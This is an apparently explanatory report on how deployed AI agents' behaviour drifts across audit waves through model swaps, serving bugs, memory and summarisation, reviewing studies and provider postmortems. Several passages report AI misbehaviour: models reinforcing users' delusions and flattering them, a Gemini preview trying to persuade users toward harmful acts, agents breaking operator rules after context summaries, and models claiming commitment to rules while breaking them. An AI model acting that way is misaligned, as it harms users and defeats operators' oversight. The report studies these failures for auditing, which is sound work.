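# Measuring behavioural drift in deployed AI agents across repeated audits

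## What does it mean for a deployed agent's behaviour to drift?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, together with the instructions, tools, memory and settings that let it carry out tasks. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, write software and sift documents. A careful company tests an agent before deploying it. The agent's behaviour has drifted if, some months later, it responds to the same questions differently by more than chance would explain.

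Such an agent involves three parties. The provider, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains the language model and runs it on its own computers. The operator builds an agent on that model and deploys it, and users talk to the agent. Most operators have no copy of the model and send requests to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The operator is therefore responsible to customers for the agent but controls only some of its parts.

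An audit measures an agent's behaviour against a stated standard on a stated date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) also requires someone other than the system's maker to do the measuring, though operators can check their own agents in much the same way. Each round of a repeated audit is called a wave. The auditor gives the agent probes (test questions or tasks), and a judge, either a person or another model, scores the replies. The set of probes for one property is called a battery.

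Suppose an online shop has an agent that decides on refunds. In January an auditor gives it 200 refund requests, and it handles 180 (90%) as the shop's policy requires. In June the auditor repeats the exercise and the agent gets 164 (82%) right, though nobody at the shop recalls changing anything.

### The layers of an agent

The bottom layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that come out of training and determine how the model turns one text into another. Only the provider can change these, unless the operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines. The serving system is the software around the weights that takes in a request, runs the model and sends back a reply. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists some of its parts: a request router, safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. The provider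 also controls the serving system, and Anthropic warns that updates to it occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even though the weights are unchanged.

The operator writes the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation (for example, "you work for this shop; pass refunds above £100 to a human"). The operator also picks a reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Models* lists settings from low to max for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and adds "none" for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

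Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An auditor who tests only with reasoning on may therefore miss a change that customers encounter with reasoning off.

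Tools are programs the agent can call, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The operator chooses them, but another company may own them. A courier, for instance, can change its tracking service without asking the shop that uses it. Memory is the information the agent carries forward, such as the conversation so far, notes about a customer and summaries of past sessions. The agent writes much of its memory from what users tell it, so this layer can change every day.

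It is not always clear who owns each layer, because providers set defaults that affect things like an agent's memory. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's service for building agents began on 30 October 2026 to compact long conversations in the background unless the operator switched this off.

Changes in separate layers of an agent can combine, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that the company lowered the default reasoning setting on 4 March 2026 to reduce delays. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep replies short. The API was unaffected.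 Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce it in its own evaluations.

An audit of an agent covers all of these layers at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model working together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and runs its tools. A provider's published test scores for a model therefore cannot replace an audit of the shop's agent.

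### Identifiers, snapshots and aliases

Every request to a model includes an identifier that specifies which model the operator wants. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider intends to keep fixed, and these often include a date. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model at any time.

Operators can't reliably tell from a model name's format whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. For older Claude models, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation onward, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot even though its name has the same format as the older alias.

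Google reserves the word "latest" for aliases and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one. It says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI repointed its `chat-latest` alias in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for production use. Dated names can also be redirected, as in June 2025, when Google pointed `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` and `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` to the stable model that succeeded them.

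### Three kinds of drift

The terms version drift and product drift come from Facchini's theory of how long audit evidence stays valid. They differ in whether the identifier still refers to the same model.

In version drift, the provider has changed how it serves the model. Say the shop's agent requests a fixed snapshot, and in April the provider tightens a safety filter. Customers who write that a toaster "burned" them or a kettle "gave me a shock" now trip the filter, and the agent sends them to a human even though the policy calls for an immediate refund. The 82% reflects a real change in the agent's behaviour, although the model's weights are the same in June as they were in January.

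In product drift, the provider has replaced, redirected or retired the model behind the identifier. The shop might have configured an alias that moved to a new model in March, and the new model applies the refund policy more strictly. Operators using `gemini-3-pro-preview` faced a similar change on 9 March 2026, when Google shut that model down and pointed the name at its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google had announced the shutdown eleven days earlier.

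Replacing an agent's underlying model can change its behaviour even when its prompt and memory stay the same. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as three parts: the model; the persona, memory and rules that the operator supplies; and the way the task reaches the agent. They switched the agent between three downloadable models and held the other parts fixed, while simulated colleagues and managers pressed it to break workplace rules. The agent kept to the rules in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs, depending on the model. Two of the three swaps changed the rate by more than rerunning the same agent did (3.3 and 2.5 points), while the third did not (0.7 points). These effects are small, and the 2.5-point change is only just distinguishable from zero in a study that did not correct for multiple comparisons. Whether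 a swap changes behaviour depends on the pair of models, so an operator has to test the particular swap it faces.

Drift in use can happen without any action by the provider. The model and its serving stay the same, but the agent's own conversations, memory or tools change its behaviour. Since January the shop's agent may have stored notes from thousands of chats, including a run of refused claims over a faulty batch of irons, and it may now rely on those refusals in unrelated cases. If so, a fresh copy with an empty memory would still score about 90%, and running one is a quick way to check.

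Besides these three, the shop's own edits can change the agent's behaviour. If a manager rewrote the system prompt in April, that may explain the shift, and a decent change log will record the edit. Provider changes are harder to spot because, as Facchini points out, the name stays the same and nothing in the response reveals the change. Asking the agent does not help either. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, every model said it was strongly committed to the rules in every run, including the runs in which it then broke them.

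### Changes that only look like drift

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged agent can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaplan cites earlier measurements of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which rerunning the same version changed its answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A null test measures how much difference chance alone produces by comparing two samples from the same unchanged agent. Kang and colleagues' definition counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between reruns.

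Leaving that step out can mislead badly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple drift statistic for two successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the types of outcome the two versions choose for a request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a human. D is the share of requests on which they differ. If an agent grants a certain refund on 90% of attempts and passes it to a human on the rest, two runs of the same unchanged agent will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so a D of 18% on such requests would not be evidence of drift. The shop's fall from 90% to 82% is stronger evidence, because with 200 independent probes and a true rate of 90%, chance would produce a gap of more than about six points only one time in twenty.

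The judge can change too. If a language model scores the replies, its own provider may update it between January and June and make it stricter. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel when it scores both waves, as long as those biases stay the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses the case where they change by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of old items that humans have already labelled. The agent can't affect those items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one judge model with another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

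Drift is a change in measured behaviour between two audit waves that is larger than chance would explain and that the audit did not cause, so it excludes changes in score that come from the questions. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 in March and the auditor keeps January's answer key, the agent loses marks for correct answers. Rewording a probe can also shift scores. An agent with memory may still hold January's probes in June, in which case the audit itself has changed the agent's behaviour.

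### The five properties

A refund score gives little information about how an agent goes wrong. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue for a profile of several properties instead of a single ranking, because one model may be more accurate than another but less calibrated, or more fluent but easier to sway. Five properties recur in audits of drift. The examples below assume that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and refunds return postage only on faulty goods.

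| Property | Definition | Sample question | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the agent's answers are correct | "How long do I have to return a kettle?" | "30 days." | "60 days." |
| False-premise resistance | How often the agent notices and corrects a false assumption in a question instead of answering as if it were true | "You refund postage on every return, so where do I claim mine?" | "We refund postage only on faulty goods. Was yours faulty?" | "You can claim it on the returns page." |
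| Calibration | The match between the agent's stated confidence and how often it is right | "Will this filter fit my 2019 machine, and how sure are you?" | "Probably; about 70%," from an agent that is right on 70% of such questions | "Yes, 99%," from the same agent |
| Anchoring | The pull of an irrelevant number or earlier suggestion on the agent's estimate | "My order number ends in 90. How many days does a repair take?" | "About 10," as it would say without the order number | "About 40." |
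| Tone | How a reply sounds, apart from what it asserts | "My parcel is late again and I'm fed up." | "I'm sorry, that's twice now. It arrives on Thursday." | "It arrives on Thursday. See our terms on delays." |

A single reply is not enough to measure calibration or anchoring. Measuring calibration takes many answers with their confidence levels, and measuring anchoring takes asking the same question with and without an irrelevant number. Tone has no answer key, so a good tone is whatever the operator has decided it wants, and a bank, for example, might prefer curt replies.

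Sycophancy affects more than one behaviour on the list. It means telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing with their errors or by praising them unduly. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin define it as a tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of the truth. A sycophantic agent will accept a false premise, such as that postage is free, because the customer seems sure of it. Its tone may also be flattering, as when it calls a customer's question excellent. An agent can show one of these behaviours without the other, since it may accept a false premise because it doesn't know the policy, or flatter a customer while correcting them.

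### Drift can be an improvement

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes checks for operators to run on model updates, reserves the term "behavioural drift" for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations. This definition suits a team guarding its software against breakage. It is awkward for an auditor, who can measure what an agent does but not what its provider intended. A definition that leaves out intention also allows drift to include improvements. *RADE* likewise treats a nonzero drift score as a list of requests to inspect, since an update may have improved the outcomes.

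Some changes are clear improvements. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in its GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna models. Results on visual tasks improved while the model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Other changes revise behaviour deliberately. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without renaming it.

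A deliberate change can cause unintended damage. The instruction that made Claude Code's replies shorter worked as Anthropic wanted and had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Conversely, the shop may want to keep a change it didn't plan. If the agent's June score fell because a new model asks for proof of purchase before paying out, that behaviour counts as an error under the January standard, but the shop may well decide to keep it and rewrite the standard.

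## What evidence is there that models change after release?

People who use a model for months notice more of its failings, so their complaints that it has got worse are weak evidence of a change. In mid-2023 many GPT-4 users believed the model had declined, but OpenAI denied having degraded it. Researchers began to measure the change that summer and have since compared other models in similar ways, finding large differences mostly where one model replaced another. The evidence that behaviour can change while a model's name and weights stay the same comes mainly from providers' reports of faults in their own systems.

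### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, and did the same for the cheaper GPT-3.5. They sent the same prompts to both snapshots through OpenAI's API, with the randomness setting turned low. The first version of the paper covered four tasks and the revised version eight. These are some of the revised results for GPT-4:

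| What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly classed as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Correct counts of "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same programs with surrounding text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
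| Multi-step questions answered by a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, ends at 1.)

Some of these changes are more in the form of the replies than in their content. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them neatly, although the prompt asked for code only. The marks stopped the programs from running. Without them, the June snapshot solved nine more of the 50 problems than the March one, a difference that could be due to chance. The search agent's rise has a similar explanation, at least in part. In one example, the March snapshot found the right answer but didn't put it in the format the agent's software required, so the agent returned an error.

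A model's total score can change much less than its individual answers do. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June snapshot must have corrected some old errors while making new ones. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion poll while still answering nearly every question. Far fewer answers changed when Chen and colleagues ran the same snapshot twice.

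All of these changes are product drift. The March and June snapshots were separate models with different dated names, and an operator who had pinned the March snapshot would have seen none of the changes until OpenAI retired it.

### Did GPT-4 forget what a prime number is?

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues' most dramatic result was on prime numbers, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% and GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The changes were much smaller in the revised figures, with GPT-4 falling from 84.0% to 51.1% and GPT-3.5 rising from 49.6% to 76.2%.

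The difference comes from the choice of questions. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed this and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

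A model's capability is what it can do, while its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from an expensive first stage of training that the provider doesn't repeat. Providers regularly shape its behaviour with later, cheaper training (fine-tuning). Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to change considerably while capability stayed roughly the same, and they saw nothing in the paper to contradict this.

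The revised test, which adds 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, strongly supports their claim for June. GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it got almost every composite right but only 2.4% of the primes, for an overall accuracy of 51.1%.

The explanation that GPT-4 gave every number the same answer holds up less well for March. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, then an overall score of 84.0% means that it also got about 70% of the composites right. A model that called every number prime would have got none of them right. However, the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal which numbers were composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called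 those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test.

That is also GPT-4's March score. The match doesn't prove that the model used this method, but the score is no evidence of a more sophisticated one. When Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers, they found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. In another answer, though, the model wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

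One undisputed change is that GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning when told to think step by step. The March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average, and the June snapshot wrote about four, enough for "[No]". The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also reproduced the loss of written steps.

The objection holds against the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability, for which there was never good evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it doesn't help an operator whose prompt worked in March and failed in June. In slides from October 2023, they summarised the finding as a need for slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. An audit that repeats a fixed set of prompts measures behaviour, so an auditor who wants to know whether an ability has gone also has to try other prompts.

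### Newer models in the same line

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, looked beyond GPT-4 for the same kind of change in four families of downloadable chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They tested three successive generations of each family on the same 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety. They asked each question using three different prompt wordings.

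Between successive generations of a model family, benchmark scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points. To estimate how much of this could be chance, Fan and colleagues simulated random scores 5,000 times, assuming that all three generations of a family had the same true success rate on each benchmark. The simulated scores moved by 2.2 points on average, so the observed movement was 3.6 times as large.

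Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse. The models also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Mistral's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed (50.8%, 51.2%, 50.0%), while Qwen's rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Gemma's score on a test of social bias stayed near 31% for two generations and then jumped to 65%.

There are reasons to be careful with the individual figures. The largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues compressed all the models to save memory. Four of the five benchmarks were altered versions of the originals. Fan and colleagues also cut off every reply after 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words, even when the prompt invited the model to reason first. A newer model that gives longer explanations could therefore score lower without being less truthful, which might partly explain Qwen's fall.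 The researchers kept only the totals, so nobody can check which answers changed.

The broad result is more secure, since it held when any one benchmark or model family was left out. The weights of a downloaded model stay fixed, so no model here changed secretly. The audit measures product drift, which is the change that occurs when an operator upgrades or an alias starts pointing to the next model. In these families, a score from the previous generation was a poor guide to the next generation's score.

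Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) encountered product drift by accident while building the test in *It's the Thought that Counts*, which measures whether models will try to persuade a simulated user to adopt harmful beliefs or commit harmful acts. Google changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it offered twice during their work, so they tested three versions: the previews from March and May 2025 and the stable release from June.

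The test barely distinguished the versions on ordinary topics, because models of that period almost always complied. The versions differed on extreme topics. The May preview tried to persuade very often on these, in clear breach of Google's policy, and Kowal and colleagues reported this to the company. In two categories, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the stable release made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. Each category had only about 20 topics, so the drop amounts to about ten topics in each, but it is still large. Kowal and colleagues partly credit their report for the improvement, which is plausible, but the comparison can't show why Google's model improved.

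Google redirected both preview names to the stable model, so an operator who kept requesting the May preview got the later model's behaviour, which in this case was better.

### A reversal behind one API name

Gemini's release dates make clear that one model had replaced another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper change in ChatGPT but could not identify the cause. The study tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking, and whether tests through the API give the same results as tests in the chat window that the public uses.

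Each conversation began with one of 14 opening prompts from an existing benchmark called Spiral-Bench. In one, the user has slept two hours and thinks that lifts are stopping in response to their thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. Each opening was tested on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat window, for a total of 56 conversations. For the chat window, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

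Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four good behaviours (such as pushing back, or suggesting outside help) and four bad ones (such as flattery, or treating a delusion as true). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the human graders' average total strength per turn.

| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
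|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat window, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as much. ChatGPT-5 behaved better through the API, but the difference was small enough that it could be chance, with 14 conversations on each side. OpenAI offered both API names specifically to give developers the models used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues list several things that could still differ between the API and the chat window, including the system prompt, tools, safety filters and a router that moves sensitive chats to another model.

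A gap like this can easily be mistaken for drift, even though both measurements cover the same period. An auditor who tested ChatGPT-4o through the API in one wave and through the chat window in the next would have recorded a large improvement in a product that hadn't changed. Conversation length also matters. In the chat window, the two models suggested help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and ChatGPT-5 towards the end, so a five-turn audit would have made ChatGPT-4o look better.

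The evidence about change over time comes from comparing Spiral-Bench's original results, which its developer collected in mid-August 2025, with those Kirgis and colleagues got from the same API names in early October. On the 14 prompts used in both tests, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August. In October it showed roughly ten times as much good as bad.

ChatGPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two dates. This makes a change in the judge or the simulated user a less likely explanation, because either would probably have shifted both models' scores. However, these ratios come from GPT-5's grading. The human graders, who saw only the October conversations, found about two and a half times as much good behaviour as bad in ChatGPT-5. The direction of the reversal looks solid, but its size depends on the grader.

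The graders also disagreed a lot. The correlation between the two humans' scores was 0.41 across all behaviours and 0.52 for the good and bad totals. They agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a reply was sycophantic at all. The main comparisons came out the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used, so the disagreement casts more doubt on the finer distinctions than on the main result. The study used only 14 openings, all about delusions, conspiracies and speculative ideas, so it also provides little evidence about how ChatGPT-5 changed on other subjects.

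Kirgis and colleagues tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. They conclude that behaviour changed dramatically even though the model and version stayed the same, which they can't know from an alias. OpenAI may have moved it to a new snapshot between August and October, which would be product drift, or changed how it served the old one, which would be version drift. Someone outside the company can't tell which from the replies.

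### Faults that providers have admitted

The best evidence for version drift is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after it began.

On 5 August Anthropic's routing software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change to how the company distributes traffic increased that share on 29 August, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Meanwhile a configuration error made several models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese words into English replies. A third bug, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

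The models' names and weights had not changed. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. For privacy reasons, engineers also had limited access to users' conversations, so they couldn't easily look at the replies people were complaining about.

An outside auditor would also have struggled to detect the fault. Suppose such a fault halves the accuracy of the online shop's refund agent, from 90% to 45%, on the requests it affects. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score drops by less than half a point. With 16% affected, it drops by about seven points, barely more than the six-point gap that chance can produce between two waves of 200 probes. The auditor would also have had to test in that particular hour and through the right service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet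 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. The team took some older hardware out of service because it gave slightly worse results. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the system restricts the model's choice of words made the model switch languages mid-sentence. These are small cases of version drift. Other causes came from changes in how people used Codex. More sessions had grown so long that the agent had to summarise and restart them, and users were connecting more tools.

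The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026 is a different kind of case because Anthropic was also the operator and had changed the agent around the model. But it again shows how hard such problems are for the company itself to find. Anthropic says that the memory bug got past human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and that two unrelated experiments then hid it from the engineers looking for it.

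### What providers promise

OpenAI has said since 2023 that models in its API stay fixed. Willison (2023), a programmer who follows the industry, quoted the company that June as saying "The models are static there," and noticed that the statement covered the API but not ChatGPT. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in 2025, some customers suspected that it was serving a cheaper, compressed copy. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, replied that the weights were the same and that the company would give a changed model a new name (quoted in Willison, 2025). He made an explicit exception for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, one of the aliases that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

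Anthropic makes a narrower promise in its report on the 2025 bugs, that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. None of the evidence here contradicts either company, because a routing error can degrade one reply in six without anyone changing the weights or intending to lower quality.

None of this evidence independently confirms them either. Chen and colleagues compared two different snapshots, Fan and colleagues compared downloaded models, Kowal and colleagues compared successive releases, and Kirgis and colleagues tested aliases. To detect version drift, an outside auditor would have to run the same probes on one pinned snapshot, by the same route, on many dates. Some audits have run for longer, such as a 13-month audit of venture screening and NewsGuard's recurring tests of chatbots on false news claims, but they can separate the two kinds of drift only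 if the auditor knows which snapshot answered each time.

Even a repair can change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic replaced the faulty word-selection step in 2025, it warned that the corrected version might treat some improbable words slightly differently, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

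## Can an agent drift when its model has not changed?

An agent can drift even if the provider has changed nothing, because the text sent to its model can change. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each time the agent acts, its software gathers text from several places and sends it to the model. The model generates its reply from only that text and its weights. If the text in June differs from the text in January, the reply can differ too.

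Much of that text changes in ordinary use. The conversation grows with every turn until the software drops or summarises the older part. Stored memory adds notes from earlier conversations. A search may add documents that match the question, such as a page of the returns policy, and editing that one page can change many answers. Each tool adds a description of what it does and, after each call, a result. If a courier's tracking service starts reporting "handed over" instead of "delivered", an agent that refunds undelivered parcels may refund some that have arrived. Some agents also build or collect tools as they work, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "tool misevolution" for unintended changes in behaviour caused by this growing collection.

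*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes how one long-running agent handles memory. After each exchange, a background process has a model write a short reflection on what worked and what failed, and turns it into structured records. Before the next exchange, another process selects relevant records and adds them to the prompt, along with a summary of recent successes and failures. By default, this added material is limited to 8,000 characters, and the least important parts are dropped first if it is too long.

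Stored facts also lose weight with age, according to the formula

c(t) = c₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where c₀ is the agent's original confidence in a fact, t is the fact's age and h is 30 days by default. A fact that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.025 after 150. An agent of this kind could therefore behave differently after a month in which nobody used it. Brady ran one copy for one user over 23 days, which is enough to show how the memory works but not how far such an agent drifts.

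### How a mistaken note spreads

Suppose the online shop refunds opened goods within 30 days, except for earphones, which it won't take back for hygiene reasons. In February a customer asks to return some opened earphones. The agent correctly refuses, but then writes itself the note "Opened items can't be refunded", which omits that the rule applies only to earphones.

In March another customer wants to return a toaster after opening the box. The software searches the agent's memory, finds the note and adds it to the prompt, and the agent refuses. It saves a record of that refusal too. By June the memory holds dozens of similar refusals, each of which looks like a precedent.

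The June audit wave used the same 200 probes as January's, 20 of which concern opened goods. The agent got 18 of those right in January and two in June. Its score on the other probes did not change, so its total fell from 180 to 164.

Deleting the February note might not fix the problem, because the agent could work out the same false rule again from the refusals it has saved. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They had agents practise household, shopping and science tasks in text simulations for ten rounds, with the models' weights fixed. One version of the agent wrote itself guidance for each task and then discarded it, while another stored the guidance for reuse. With Llama 4 Scout, the first version completed 54.7% of new household tasks and the second 26.7%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was much smaller (96.0%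 against 92.7%). These results show that stored guidance can do harm. The evidence that deleted errors return is weaker, since it consists of correlations between older and newer rules.

Notes can become faulty even when the experience behind them is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, using the correct solution. By the tenth round, its accuracy on those same puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop. One common fault, also found in the shop's note, was that a lesson no longer included the conditions under which it applied.

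Zhang and colleagues also gave newer models full control over their own notes during a long run of puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the models solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Every model improved before it declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 ended ahead of where it started. An auditor who tested that agent only at the beginning and the end would record an eight-point gain and miss the ten-point fall after the peak.

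### Remembering what users believe

Memory can also make an agent more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user argues for a mistaken view, and later asked the model a question on the same subject. The model saw either nothing of the earlier conversation, all of it, or notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. Bensal and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.2 gave the user's wrong answer to a question it normally answered correctly.

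On moral questions this happened 1.0% of the time with no history and 5.7% with the full conversation. With notes the rate was between 18.1% and 41.2%, depending on the memory product. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where notes raised the rate from about 1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Mem0, the product with the highest rate on moral questions, supplied an average of only 47 tokens of notes. Such notes tend to include the user's claims but omit the assistant's objections. When the user had accepted the correction in the earlier conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

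Those conversations were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with two weeks of real context from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement of any context type they tested, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Memories of past successes can have a more dangerous effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent carried out 0.6% of harmful requests before it accumulated strategies from earlier work and 20.6% afterwards.

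### When a summary loses the rules

Many agents summarise long conversations to save space, and OpenAI's service for building agents has done so by default since October 2026. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an operator's rules survive this summarising. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and worked through routine material before getting a request that would break the rule.

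While the rule was in view, no model broke it. After a single summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Three judges rechecked 81 runs and decided by majority whether the summary had kept the rule. None of the 18 runs whose summary kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the 63 whose summary lost it.

Violations of house rules rose by 50 points, while violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only six. Rules in the system prompt were unaffected because the software did not summarise that part. The shop's £100 refund limit would therefore survive in the system prompt, but might be lost if a manager had typed it into the conversation. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and raising the word limit from 15 to 300 cut violations from 28% to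 7%. An audit made up of short conversations would miss the problem because it would never trigger a summary.

### Persona change in long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a long working session changes an agent's manner. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming, from people using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. At several points in each session, they copied it, added an unrelated question to the copy and discarded the copy after the reply. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a new chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python.

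For comparison, Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the manner of a programming assistant. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means real work moved the model away from its usual manner.

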